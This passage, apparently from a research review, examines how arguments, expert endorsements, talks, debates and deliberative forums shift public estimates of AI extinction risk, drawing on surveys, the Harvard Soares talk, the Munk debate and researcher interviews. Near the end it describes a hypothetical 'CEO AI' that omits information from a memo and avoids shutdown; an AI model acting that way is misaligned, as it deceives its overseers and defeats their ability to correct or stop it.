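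Rethink Priorities warned in the April 2023 survey that more work was needed to ensure such questions captured meaningful attitudes rather than "pseudo-opinions". There is more reason to expect real opinions now. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction was about five times as high in 2026 as in late 2022. Gallup's 1% doesn't contradict this, because a person can expect AI to threaten humanity eventually and still think prices or immigration are the country's main problem today. But most participants in the early experiments had not thought of AI as a possible cause of extinction, so the results may be weak evidence of how an argument affects someone who has already considered it.

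### Whether a shift is a change of belief

Zaller's account offers a simple explanation of why people become more worried after reading an argument. Take the woman with eight considerations, whose answers average 25%, and give her an argument for catastrophe that she hasn't heard before. Because she has just read it, it is sure to be among the three considerations that come to mind. The other two still come from her original eight, so her average answer rises to 50%:

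(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.50

A month later, the argument no longer stands out to her. It is one of nine considerations, three of which now point to catastrophe, so her average answer is 33%. Two-thirds of the shift has faded, although she has forgotten nothing and heard no objections. Coppock found about as much fading within ten days.

If she already knew the argument, it was one of her two reasons to expect a catastrophe. Reading it again brings it to mind, and her average answer rises to about 43%. A month later, the average is back at 25%. A Bayesian should hardly change her answer in this case, since she has learned nothing. Researchers who ask for p(doom) immediately after the reading could easily mistake this temporary rise for a change of belief. The most direct way to distinguish the two is to ask again a month later.

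The example is crude, since real people don't weigh every consideration equally or recall them at random. But it shows that even a large shift can come mostly from what people happen to be thinking about. It also suggests that reading objections last might have had such a strong effect in the first AI Impacts poll because the objections were freshest in people's minds.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain if the answers are mere noise. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability for existential harm by nearly the same amount in two large, separate samples. If everyone had answered at random, the groups would have differed only by chance, and such similar shifts would have been very unlikely. These results count much more against Converse's idea of random answers than against Zaller's account, because bringing the same consideration to everyone's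 mind would also move answers consistently in one direction.

Stable poll results do not by themselves show that people have firm opinions about AI catastrophe. In 2023, YouGov found that 18% of Americans were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and the figures were almost exactly the same in spring 2026. Totals would also stay about the same from year to year if people answered by tossing coins, even though individuals would keep changing their answers.

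The correlations between people's answers are more informative. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, people who thought AI was likelier to cause extinction within 50 years also tended to worry more about it and to be more in favour of pausing some AI research. Random answers wouldn't be correlated like this. Worry was more closely related to expecting AI to do more harm than good in general than to expecting extinction. Many people therefore seem to have a real attitude toward AI as a whole, which they draw on when asked about extinction, much as Schuman and Presser's respondents drew on their general views to judge an unfamiliar bill. An argument that changed this broader attitude would probably have a more lasting effect than one that only changed people's estimates of extinction risk.

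An experiment could measure how much of a shift comes from being reminded of the danger. One group would read a full argument, another would read only that some people think AI could cause human extinction, and a third would read about something else. The reminder should not mention who those people are, since learning that experts are worried could itself be a reason to worry. If the reminder raised p(doom) almost as much as the full argument did, the argument's reasoning would account for little of the shift. AI Impacts' control argument about music came close to such a reminder. Most of the real arguments raised estimates more than it did, which suggests that their content mattered, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

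## Expert endorsement compared with the argument itself

Learning that experts are worried can be a reason to worry, even for someone who never hears why. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have not read the research. When an essay arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe also quotes a famous scientist who agrees, readers get both an argument and an expert endorsement cue (the information that experts hold a view, without their reasons). If the cue causes most of the rise in readers' p(doom), the rise is weak evidence of how people respond to arguments.

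### Separating the source from the reasons

To tell the two apart, researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. One would read the reasons with no endorsement, one the endorsement with no reasons, one both, and one an unrelated text of similar length. Suppose the average p(doom) afterwards came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | No endorsement | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
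| **No reasons** | 20% | 23% |
| **Reasons** | 24% | 25% |

The endorsement alone adds three points and the reasons alone add four, but together they add five, not seven. Some overlap would make sense, because an endorsement suggests that good reasons exist and so adds less for someone who has just read them. The two could also reinforce each other, if people read an argument more carefully once they know who believes it. Measuring either effect as precisely as the average effect of the endorsement takes about four times as many participants.

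Researchers can also attribute the same argument to different sources. This shows whether a scientist's name makes the argument more persuasive, but not how the name alone would affect people's beliefs, because every group reads the argument.

### The argument from expert opinion

One of the ten arguments in the AI Impacts polls consisted almost entirely of expert endorsement. In the published version, AI Impacts names AI researchers, forecasting experts and a few other groups as the people best placed to judge the risk. It says their median members often put a substantial probability on human extinction or similar disempowerment, but doesn't explain why they think so.

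The text about expert opinion did worse at raising p(doom) than any other, including the control argument about music. Katja Grace found this interesting because people constantly cite expert opinion in public to justify their concern. However, so few people read each text that this one may have come last by chance.

A commenter on the AI Impacts results described the change as a downward shift and suggested that it happened because people first state a higher p(doom) than they really believe, then move toward the number in the text. The commenter quotes that number as 5%, but the published list gives a range of 0.4% to 5%. The median participant had said 11% before reading anything, so the experts in the text were less worried than the typical reader.

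Even a small shift toward the experts' figure of 5% could cancel the rise that a typical argument produced. A reader who moves a quarter of the way goes from 11% to 9.5%, or from 1% to 2%. But the average first answer was 24%, 19 points above the experts' figure, so the falls would outweigh the rises. If everyone moved just 7% of the way, the average would drop by 1.3 points, which would be enough to cancel the rise.

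In psychology, "anchoring" is a pull toward any number a person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. Readers here may have had a more sensible reason to change their estimates. A reader who puts the risk at 11%, trusts the experts, and learns that they say 5% has good reason to lower her estimate, even though the text was meant to argue that the danger is real.

The first half of the commenter's explanation also has some support, since asking for percentages may inflate estimates of unlikely events. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's true estimates must be much lower than the 15% median in the Rethink Priorities survey, because they consider several other risks bigger. If so, the experts' 5% could be lower than the estimate a reader states but higher than the one she actually holds. Reading it might then lower her stated p(doom) but make her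 more worried, so a good experiment would ask about both p(doom) and worry.

Researchers could test this by varying the number. They wouldn't have to deceive anyone, because Rethink Priorities cites real estimates from well-known figures that range from 2% (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) to over 90% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI). One group would read a low estimate, another would read a high one, and a third would read only that experts are worried. A fourth would read an irrelevant number, such as the percentage of households that own a piano.

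If people move toward the number they read, the low estimate should lower the average answer and the high one should raise it. If the irrelevant figure about pianos shifts answers as much as the experts' figure does, the cause is anchoring in the strict sense. If only the experts' figure shifts them, people are deferring to experts. If neither does, the original text may have been unpersuasive. The experiment also needs the group that sees no number, because people who start with very high answers tend to give lower ones the second time anyway.

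### The public and the 2023 extinction statement

In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares recount that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement gives no reasons, so together with its signatories it is close to a pure endorsement cue. It also gives no probability, so readers have no low figure to move their own estimates toward.

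Several pollsters asked the public about the sentence. The table uses results from Rethink Priorities, Kestin and Soares, and AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that AI Impacts later updated. One poll was for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI.

| Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 59% | 26% |
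| Americans, YouGov, June 2023 | 55% | 18% |
| US voters, YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 70% | 11% |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% | Not given |

The students' lower figure fits the Rethink Priorities poll, where people aged 18 to 24 disagreed most. The gap between the two YouGov polls is harder to explain, but the second sampled voters and asked many other questions about AI's dangers, which may have made some people more worried. A UK government survey also found broad agreement with the sentence in every country it covered.

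None of this shows how much the signatories influenced people's answers. No pollster appears to have shown a random half of respondents the sentence with the names and the rest the sentence alone. Even a poll that left the names out would not have measured reactions to the sentence alone, because some people will have heard about the signatories in the news.

The closest test concerns a different document, a spring 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing certain large AI systems. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 US citizens one of three versions of a question about such a pause. Among those whose version didn't mention the letter, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. Among those told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", 61% supported one. Among those also told that critics thought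 the letter overstated the risks, 60% did.

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with about 333 people per version, the four-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points, so the endorsement could have had no effect or raised support by ten points. The second version also mentioned the leaders' fears, so the comparison didn't test the endorsement alone.

YouGov had used the same wording in a poll of 20,810 adults shortly after the letter came out, and 69% supported a pause. That was eight points more than in the second poll, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The second poll sampled citizens instead of all adults, came later and asked different questions first. Some combination of these changes made about twice as much difference as mentioning the technology leaders did.

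### The reasons people give

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey of 1,101 Americans. Respondents said whether they agreed with the statement and briefly explained why. The researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
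|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no physical body | Under 1% |

Many of these people objected more to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war than to the idea that AI is dangerous. One thought it "a little extreme", and others brought up climate change, which the sentence doesn't mention. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other priorities mattered more (43% compared with 28%). Some who rejected the idea of extinction still wanted controls on AI. A shorter sentence without the comparison might therefore have drawn fewer objections, though it might also have seemed less serious.

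None of the themes is about who signed the statement, but this is weak evidence that people ignore experts, because someone who sees only a sentence has no reason to comment on its signatories. The researchers didn't sort the reasons given by people who agreed. Many of those people just repeated that AI was risky. One wrote that it "has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously". Someone could give that answer because they had followed the argument for years, trusted Hinton or disliked chatbots.

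Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold a view and may construct a reason when asked. For example, nuclear war was prominent in the answers. People may have disagreed because they cared more about nuclear war, or they may have disagreed out of a general feeling and then found an objection in the sentence they were shown. People may also have several reasons, so answering the one they give may not change their view. An experiment could randomly assign people a reply to their own stated objection or to someone else's. If stated objections are the real obstacles, replies to people's own objections should change their views more.

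### Scientists and journalists as messengers

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied both the message and its source. They randomly assigned Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts, and analysed 2,142 responses after excluding people who rushed or failed a check. The two positive texts described how AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. The two negative texts warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each message had two nearly identical versions, one crediting a scientist or scientific study and the other a news article.

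Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5.

| Message | Credited to scientists | Credited to the news |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content shifted people's answers by 10 to 15% of the scale's length, while the source shifted them by at most 1%. In both cases the news version did slightly better. Across the many other outcomes, the source affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

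People also reported opinions less extreme than those in the text they had read. When asked to rate AI's impact as the text described it, readers of the positive versions gave an average rating above 70, and readers of the negative versions gave one below −70. Their own opinions moved only about a third of the way from the control group's average to those figures.

The negative texts also lowered ratings of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points, even though they discussed only electricity and emissions, and this held regardless of the source credited. The positive texts had no clear effect on those ratings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this could be because the positive texts were about buildings, whereas the negative ones were about AI more generally.

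Expert endorsement may still matter for beliefs about catastrophe. Every text contained facts and figures, so the experiment shows that crediting scientists added little to them. No group read only that scientists were worried. The contrast between sources was also mild, since a reader could easily assume that a news article with such precise figures was reporting scientists' work. Brodeur and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of a fifth of a standard deviation, twice the effect that Coppock considers typical of a whole persuasive message, so they could have missed a modest advantage for scientists.

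How far the result applies also depends on the subject. People can measure electricity use, and a comparison with Ireland is easy to grasp. Readers can't similarly check whether a future AI system would resist shutdown, so they might rely more on experts. They might just as easily decide that nobody is an expert on an event that has never happened. The result applies best to essays that make a detailed case and mention a scientist in passing, where it suggests that most of the persuasion comes from the case.

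### Messages about scientific consensus

Climate researchers have tested expert endorsement presented with little argument. In the standard experiment, people read that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tried this message with 10,527 people, along with a newer message adding that scientists agree that climate change is a crisis.

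The classic message reduced people's misperceptions of how far scientists agree by *d* = 0.47, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the answers. At 0.47, a random person who read the message would be more accurate than a random person who didn't about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The message mostly changed people's beliefs about scientific agreement, which it had just described to them, and increased their own belief in climate change only slightly.

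Researchers disagree about how much this second, smaller effect matters. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed that perceived consensus is a "gateway belief". They argued that when people learn that scientists agree, they become more convinced and worried themselves, and then more willing to support action. The law professor Dan Kahan reanalysed their data and replied that the consensus message had changed what people thought scientists believed but had little or no effect on people's own beliefs.

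The 27-country results are compatible with a gateway effect that occurs in few people. Such an effect is also difficult to demonstrate, because researchers randomise the message and not the perception of consensus. People who come to see more agreement among scientists may already have been readier to accept climate change.

Expert endorsement can even reduce belief. *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025) reports an experiment in which 6,114 participants learned that 58% of experts agree that intelligent alien life exists. Among the 5,106 who correctly recalled the figure, about 95% had thought beforehand that such life definitely or probably exists. That share hardly changed afterwards, but the share who said "definitely" fell from 60.5% to 55.7%, and average belief fell by *d* = 0.11.

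This closely resembles the proposed explanation of the AI Impacts result, as the experts were again less convinced than the public. The evidence is inconclusive because this was a before-after survey and most people started at the top of the scale.

| Claim | What people read about experts | Where people started | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing climate change | Near-unanimous agreement | Many underestimated the agreement | Slight rise |
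| Intelligent alien life exists | 58% agree | 95% thought it at least probable | Slight fall |
| AI will cause extinction or disempowerment | Median estimates up to 5% | Median of 11%, average of 24% | Smallest rise of eleven texts, or a fall |

In all three cases, people seem to have moved a little toward the experts' view, whatever that view was. If so, an endorsement should raise p(doom) only among people who are less worried than the experts it describes.

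### Why a divided field changes the comparison

AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe, whereas climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet. Field says prominent researchers hold "dramatically different views" on the risk from AI that matches human abilities. Most of them also express their view as a probability. A median of 5% means that the typical researcher thinks catastrophe is unlikely but takes it far more seriously than people usually take a risk of everyone dying. A writer can truthfully report either point, and the two would probably push readers in opposite directions.

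A signed statement lists only the people who signed it. Hundreds of names show that concern is not confined to a few eccentrics, but they don't show what share of the field agrees. A climate consensus message gives the share of climate scientists who agree, and it is impressive because so few dissent. Someone who reads an AI statement may know that researchers as famous as its signatories reject it.

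People also dispute who counts as an expert. Field found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. A worried reader might therefore give those researchers' opinions less weight, though a sceptic could reply that people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. AI Impacts listed a more basic objection to its own argument from expert opinion, which is that most of the groups it cites have no proven skill at forecasting, and none has shown it can forecast speculative events more than five years ahead.

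In the YouGov experiment, support for a pause barely changed when the question mentioned critics, which suggests that hearing about disagreement may not matter much. But the question described the critics in a single sentence and gave no numbers. For a fairer comparison with climate research, respondents would need to see what share of AI researchers hold each view.

### Warnings from named scientists and company heads

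Few experiments isolate the effect of a particular person's warning. The Existential Risk Observatory surveys don't, although some of their items featured well-known AI scientists. *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that compared information about AI risk from scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science figures and an AI. The experiment took place in April 2026 with 635 Chinese adults, and its measures include fear of AI and how credible people found the information. With about 53 people in each of twelve groups, it can detect large differences between sources but not the small ones typical of persuasion.

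A chief executive who says that his own product could be catastrophic seems to be speaking against his interests, which should make the warning more believable. But the warning also implies that the product is extremely powerful, which may serve his interests. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling calls such talk "part fundraising" and part self-justification. The article also reports that some executives think the concern is genuine.

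By Bayes' rule, an executive's alarm about AI should change a listener's p(doom) a good deal if she thinks he is risking his business by voicing it, but hardly at all if she thinks executives exaggerate to attract investors. Many Americans probably lean toward the more suspicious view, since 82% of voters in the July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves.

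## Talks, debates and public deliberation

People who read an essay about AI risk can't question its author and often see no reply to it. A live event can let them ask questions and hear a reply, but they may also be swayed by the speaker's charm or by applause from the people around them. Few studies have measured beliefs before and after such events, and the most detailed one covers a single evening.

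### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, summarising his book's argument that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after, and compared the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

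The average p(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3 for someone who starts at the average. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, 6 gave a lower one and 54 chose the same range. If each of the 35 people who changed had been equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would occur about once in 8,500 times. In percentage points, an hour with a leading advocate had about the same effect as the articles and videos in the Existential Risk Observatory's first surveys, although the Harvard audience started out far more worried.

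The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but largely because of the answer format. The median is the answer of the middle person, here the 45th of 89. If 44 people choose a range above 60%, the median is 50%, and if one more person does, it is 70%. The mean is a better measure of how far the audience moved.

After the event, Kestin and Soares also asked people how much they had previously heard or read about the argument. The newcomers moved most.

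| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining person, who had heard nothing about it, raised their estimate. This is roughly what one would expect if people respond to arguments they haven't heard before. The four groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't just have more room to rise. Random answering is also unlikely to explain the pattern, because some of the 15 people with little familiarity would then have lowered their estimates.

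Participants reported their familiarity with the subject after the talk, so whether they changed their minds may have influenced their answers. People who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they hadn't known much about the subject, while those who were unmoved may have decided that they had already heard the arguments. Asking about familiarity before the talk would have avoided this. People who know a subject well may also be less susceptible to social pressure, which would produce the same gradient even if nobody had learned anything.

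The fall among self-described experts is based on two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the objections, but they call the evidence weak. They report a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, meaning the result is four times as likely under the best-fitting explanation as under pure chance. Seeing two coins both land tails would give the same ratio in favour of the theory that they always land tails.

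People's first estimates didn't significantly predict who changed their estimates. That is compatible with parallel persuasion, in which sceptics and believers change their views similarly, but a sample of 89 could easily be too small to show a moderate difference between them.

The people who came to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* chose to attend, and 40 of the 129 who answered the first survey did not answer the second. Those 40 may have been less impressed. If none of them had changed their answer, the average rise across all 129 people would still have been about 4.4 points, so missing answers don't explain the whole rise unless many of the 40 became less worried.

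The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. The organisers told people that they would compare views before and after the event, which made the purpose of the second survey obvious. A second audience could have served as a control by hearing an hour on AI in medicine and answering the same questions.

Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote the study, and Kestin moderated. Anonymous answers and simple counts leave little room to distort the data, but an author with a stake in the event still decides which results to stress. The abstract reports the rise in the median but not the much smaller rise in the mean.

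### Does greater confidence show real updating?

People also became surer of their estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. Those whose p(doom) rose tended to gain more confidence (the rank correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Kestin and Soares argue that this is evidence of real updating, because people felt clearer about their new views.

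Bayesian updating gives this argument some support. In models that average an old estimate with new evidence, the new estimate is more precise than the old one, so someone who learns something should usually become more confident. But that should happen whichever way the evidence points, and even if the estimate doesn't change. Real updating can also make a person less confident. Someone who was sure the risk was 3%, and then hears a good argument she can't answer, should probably be less sure of any number.

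A rise in confidence doesn't rule out the other explanations either. People who want to please the speaker can report more confidence as well as a higher estimate. If Scott Alexander is right that a skilled arguer can convince a layperson of almost anything, the layperson will presumably feel confident too. Spending an hour on any subject may also make people feel well informed, and some people at Harvard became more confident without changing their estimate.

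The link between the change in p(doom) and the change in confidence probably also exists among people who were equally familiar with the argument. Familiarity might explain some of the correlation, since people who knew little about the subject gained most on both measures. But the published correlations with familiarity are −0.38 for the change in p(doom) and −0.24 for the change in confidence. If familiarity were the only link, the two changes would have a correlation of about 0.09 (0.38 × 0.24), well below 0.29. This is a rough check, and a vague question about familiarity won't capture all the differences between people.

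The rise in confidence makes it less likely that people were answering at random, but it doesn't show whether they weighed the argument or were swayed by a good speaker. One way to test this would be to have an equally able sceptic address a similar audience. If that audience's p(doom) fell and its confidence rose just as much, we could infer little from greater confidence about the quality of the argument.

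### Audience votes at debates

Kestin raised objections at the Harvard event, but nobody was assigned to argue against Soares. Formal debates have two opposing teams, and many organisers poll the audience before and after, then declare the side that gained more votes the winner.

The best-known debate on AI risk took place on 22 June 2023, on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it (von Wendt, 2023, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*). The organisers first announced a final vote of 61% for and 39% against, then changed it to 64% and 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence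 Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for the opponents. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, put the opponents' gain at four points, a difference that rounding could explain.

The final vote is unreliable. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected votes by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people replied. Even a random sample of 500 would have had a margin of error of about four points, which is larger than the swing. The people who replied were not a random sample either, since those with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought a show of hands among the people visible behind the stage looked almost even.

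In its summary of a news story about the debate, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The totals don't show this, because a swing is the difference between the numbers of people who switch each way. Each row below describes an audience of 100 people that starts at 67 to 33 and ends at 64 to 36.

| Possible explanation | Supporters who switch | Opponents who switch | Total who switch |
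|---|---|---|---|
| Only supporters change their minds | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| About 9% of each side switches | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Many people switch both ways | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| As many people switch as possible | 36 | 33 | 69 |

The scoring also favors the side that starts with fewer supporters. In the second row, both teams persuade the same share of the other side, but the opponents win because they had twice as many people to persuade. A small swing away from the majority therefore doesn't show that the minority had the better arguments.

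People's beliefs can also change without changing their votes. The motion didn't say how probable a catastrophe must be to count as an "existential threat", so a listener whose p(doom) fell from 60% to 10% might still vote for it, and another might switch sides after moving from 6% to 4%. The published percentages included no undecided voters, so some people may have picked a side almost at random both times. If people lean toward whichever argument they have just heard, two good speakers on opposite sides could also raise and then lower the same listener's estimate, leaving it roughly where it began.

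One commenter on von Wendt's post moved against the rest of the audience. The commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but moved toward Bengio, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with. Familiarity may explain much of the apparent lack of movement in debates. In *Reducing Polarization on Abortion, Guns and Immigration* (2022), about 10% of participants reported changing their views after they could listen to short recordings of other people's arguments. Of those who hadn't changed, about half said they already knew the arguments, and most of the others said they found them unconvincing. Before the Munk debate in June 2023, 92% of the audience said they were open to changing their minds, but even people who meant it may not have heard anything new.

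Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they have records of how each person voted. The American series Intelligence Squared has collected these records since 2012, according to *Winning a Debate*, so researchers can count how many people switched from "for" to "against" and how many switched the other way.

The swing was much larger in a 2016 Intelligence Squared debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of AI". According to Vice's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence*, support in the hall rose from 30% to 59%, opposition fell from 41% to 30%, and the undecided fell from 29% to 11%. If the same people voted both times, at least 29% of them changed their answer. The reporter, who had arrived as an optimist about AI, was one of them. But the online vote went the other way, and the result is weak evidence about fear of catastrophe, since one of the speakers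 who urged distrust mocked the idea of killer robots. An attendee writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, recalled that the double negative had confused people. Some may have first voted "against" thinking this meant against AI, and then corrected themselves.

The attendee also suspected that some voters had cheated. Because the side that gains the most wins, a supporter of the motion can help it by voting against it at the start and for it at the end. Epstein, in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, acknowledges the same weakness in the debates he runs at the Soho Forum in New York. He counts only people who vote both times. He thinks that cheating on the two sides tends to cancel out, but he treats any margin under five points as a tie, which applied to 14 of his first 60 debates and would also apply to the Munk Debate.

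Even honest votes may partly reflect how much people enjoyed each team. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) analyzed transcripts of Intelligence Squared debates. The two sides drew similar amounts of laughter and applause during their opening speeches, but the eventual winners drew more laughter in the discussion that followed. The researchers took this as a sign that the votes are meaningful. It could also mean that being funny wins votes, or that people laugh more at the jokes of a side they have come to agree with.

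At a student debate at University College London, about two-thirds raised their hands when a participant asked who thought AI was an existential risk, the organiser recalls in *Some thoughts from a university AI debate*. That is close to the Munk audience's opening vote, but with only one show of hands, we can't know whether the debate changed anyone's mind.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

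The audience at a talk or debate buys tickets and listens for an hour or two. In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a broad sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the same survey before and after. A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members, lasts longer and ends with recommendations. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies would both be good ways to study how people respond to the full case for and against expecting an AI catastrophe, but no organiser appears to have published p(doom) estimates from before and after one.

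The largest of these projects was about how chatbots should behave. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion. Participants considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations or be available for romantic relationships (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum*). Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without joining the discussions.

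Participants in all four countries came to see AI more favourably.

| Country | Rise in the share who said AI has a positive impact (points) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | 4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |

These changes are among participants and are not adjusted for any change among people who didn't take part. Participants became more positive about AI even though their agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose, by over 11 points in Spain and the United States.

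The discussions may not have been the only cause. The share of people who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose between the surveys, by 7 to 12 points depending on the country, and people who tried a chatbot for the first time may have liked it. The comparison group also doesn't fully solve the problem of self-selection. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, whereas 74% of the comparison group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may respond differently from people who are only willing to complete a survey.

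A Swiss citizens' assembly came closer to the subject of catastrophe. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that before the assembly, 63% of 734 surveyed residents of French-speaking Switzerland said they were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In November 2025, 40 of those surveyed met for four days, heard from experts and politicians, and wrote 20 proposals on topics such as jobs, copyright and cybercrime. They also asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own. In the exit survey, participants viewed AI more favourably on average than before, but the report gives no new figure for concern about uncontrollable AI.

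Other projects have had narrower agendas. In October 2025, 254 people discussed algorithms that help decide matters such as hiring and housing, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The Freeman Spogli Institute at Stanford reported that participants in a forum on AI agents preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to riskier ones if there were safeguards.

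The Meta and Swiss participants became more favourable to AI, while the Harvard audience became more worried about it. The groups discussed different things, so this contrast doesn't show that longer or more balanced discussion calms people down. Someone who spends a weekend deciding how chatbots should behave, for example, may come to think of AI as a product that people can regulate. To separate the effects of deliberation and agenda, organisers would have to give both kinds of audience the same arguments about catastrophe.

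*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Its members would almost certainly discuss the risk of catastrophe. The organisers could test how the assembly changes beliefs by inviting a random half of the volunteers and asking everyone, invited or not, for their p(doom) before the assembly, just after it and some months later. They would also need to follow up people who accepted an invitation and then dropped out, and to publish how many people raised their estimates and how many lowered them, because most of these changes could cancel out in the totals.

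## Interviews and surveys of AI researchers who met the arguments

Most participants in these experiments had no way to check the technical premises, such as the claim that training can give a system goals its developers didn't intend. Machine-learning researchers build these systems, so they should be better at judging whether the argument contains a mistake. Several studies show which premises these researchers accept, but few measured whether hearing the argument changed their minds.

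### The Gates interviews

In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates talked with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. An online archive, *Interviews*, holds the anonymised transcripts of the 83 who agreed to share them.

Gates presented the argument in steps, first asking whether progress since 2012 would ever lead to very general AI, perhaps able to do every current human job, including a chief executive's. Gates then described a "CEO AI" whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. Developers struggle to express human values mathematically, so the system might pursue something slightly different from what they meant (the alignment problem). Finally, the CEO AI predicts that its plans will fail if people shut it down.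 If it needs people to approve a one-page memo, it could leave out whatever might make them refuse. Its incentive to avoid shutdown is instrumental and requires no survival instinct.

| Claim | People who answered | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very general AI will eventually exist | 96 | 73 | 30 |
| Such systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 |
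| Such systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and this is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 |

The analysis of the interviews counts people as accepting a claim if they accepted it at any point, which is generous. Of 95 people, 55 accepted the claim about designers' intentions at some point and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both and at most 37 accepted it throughout. Accepting a claim is also weak evidence of a person's p(doom), because "dangerous" could describe anything from a faulty product to extinction.

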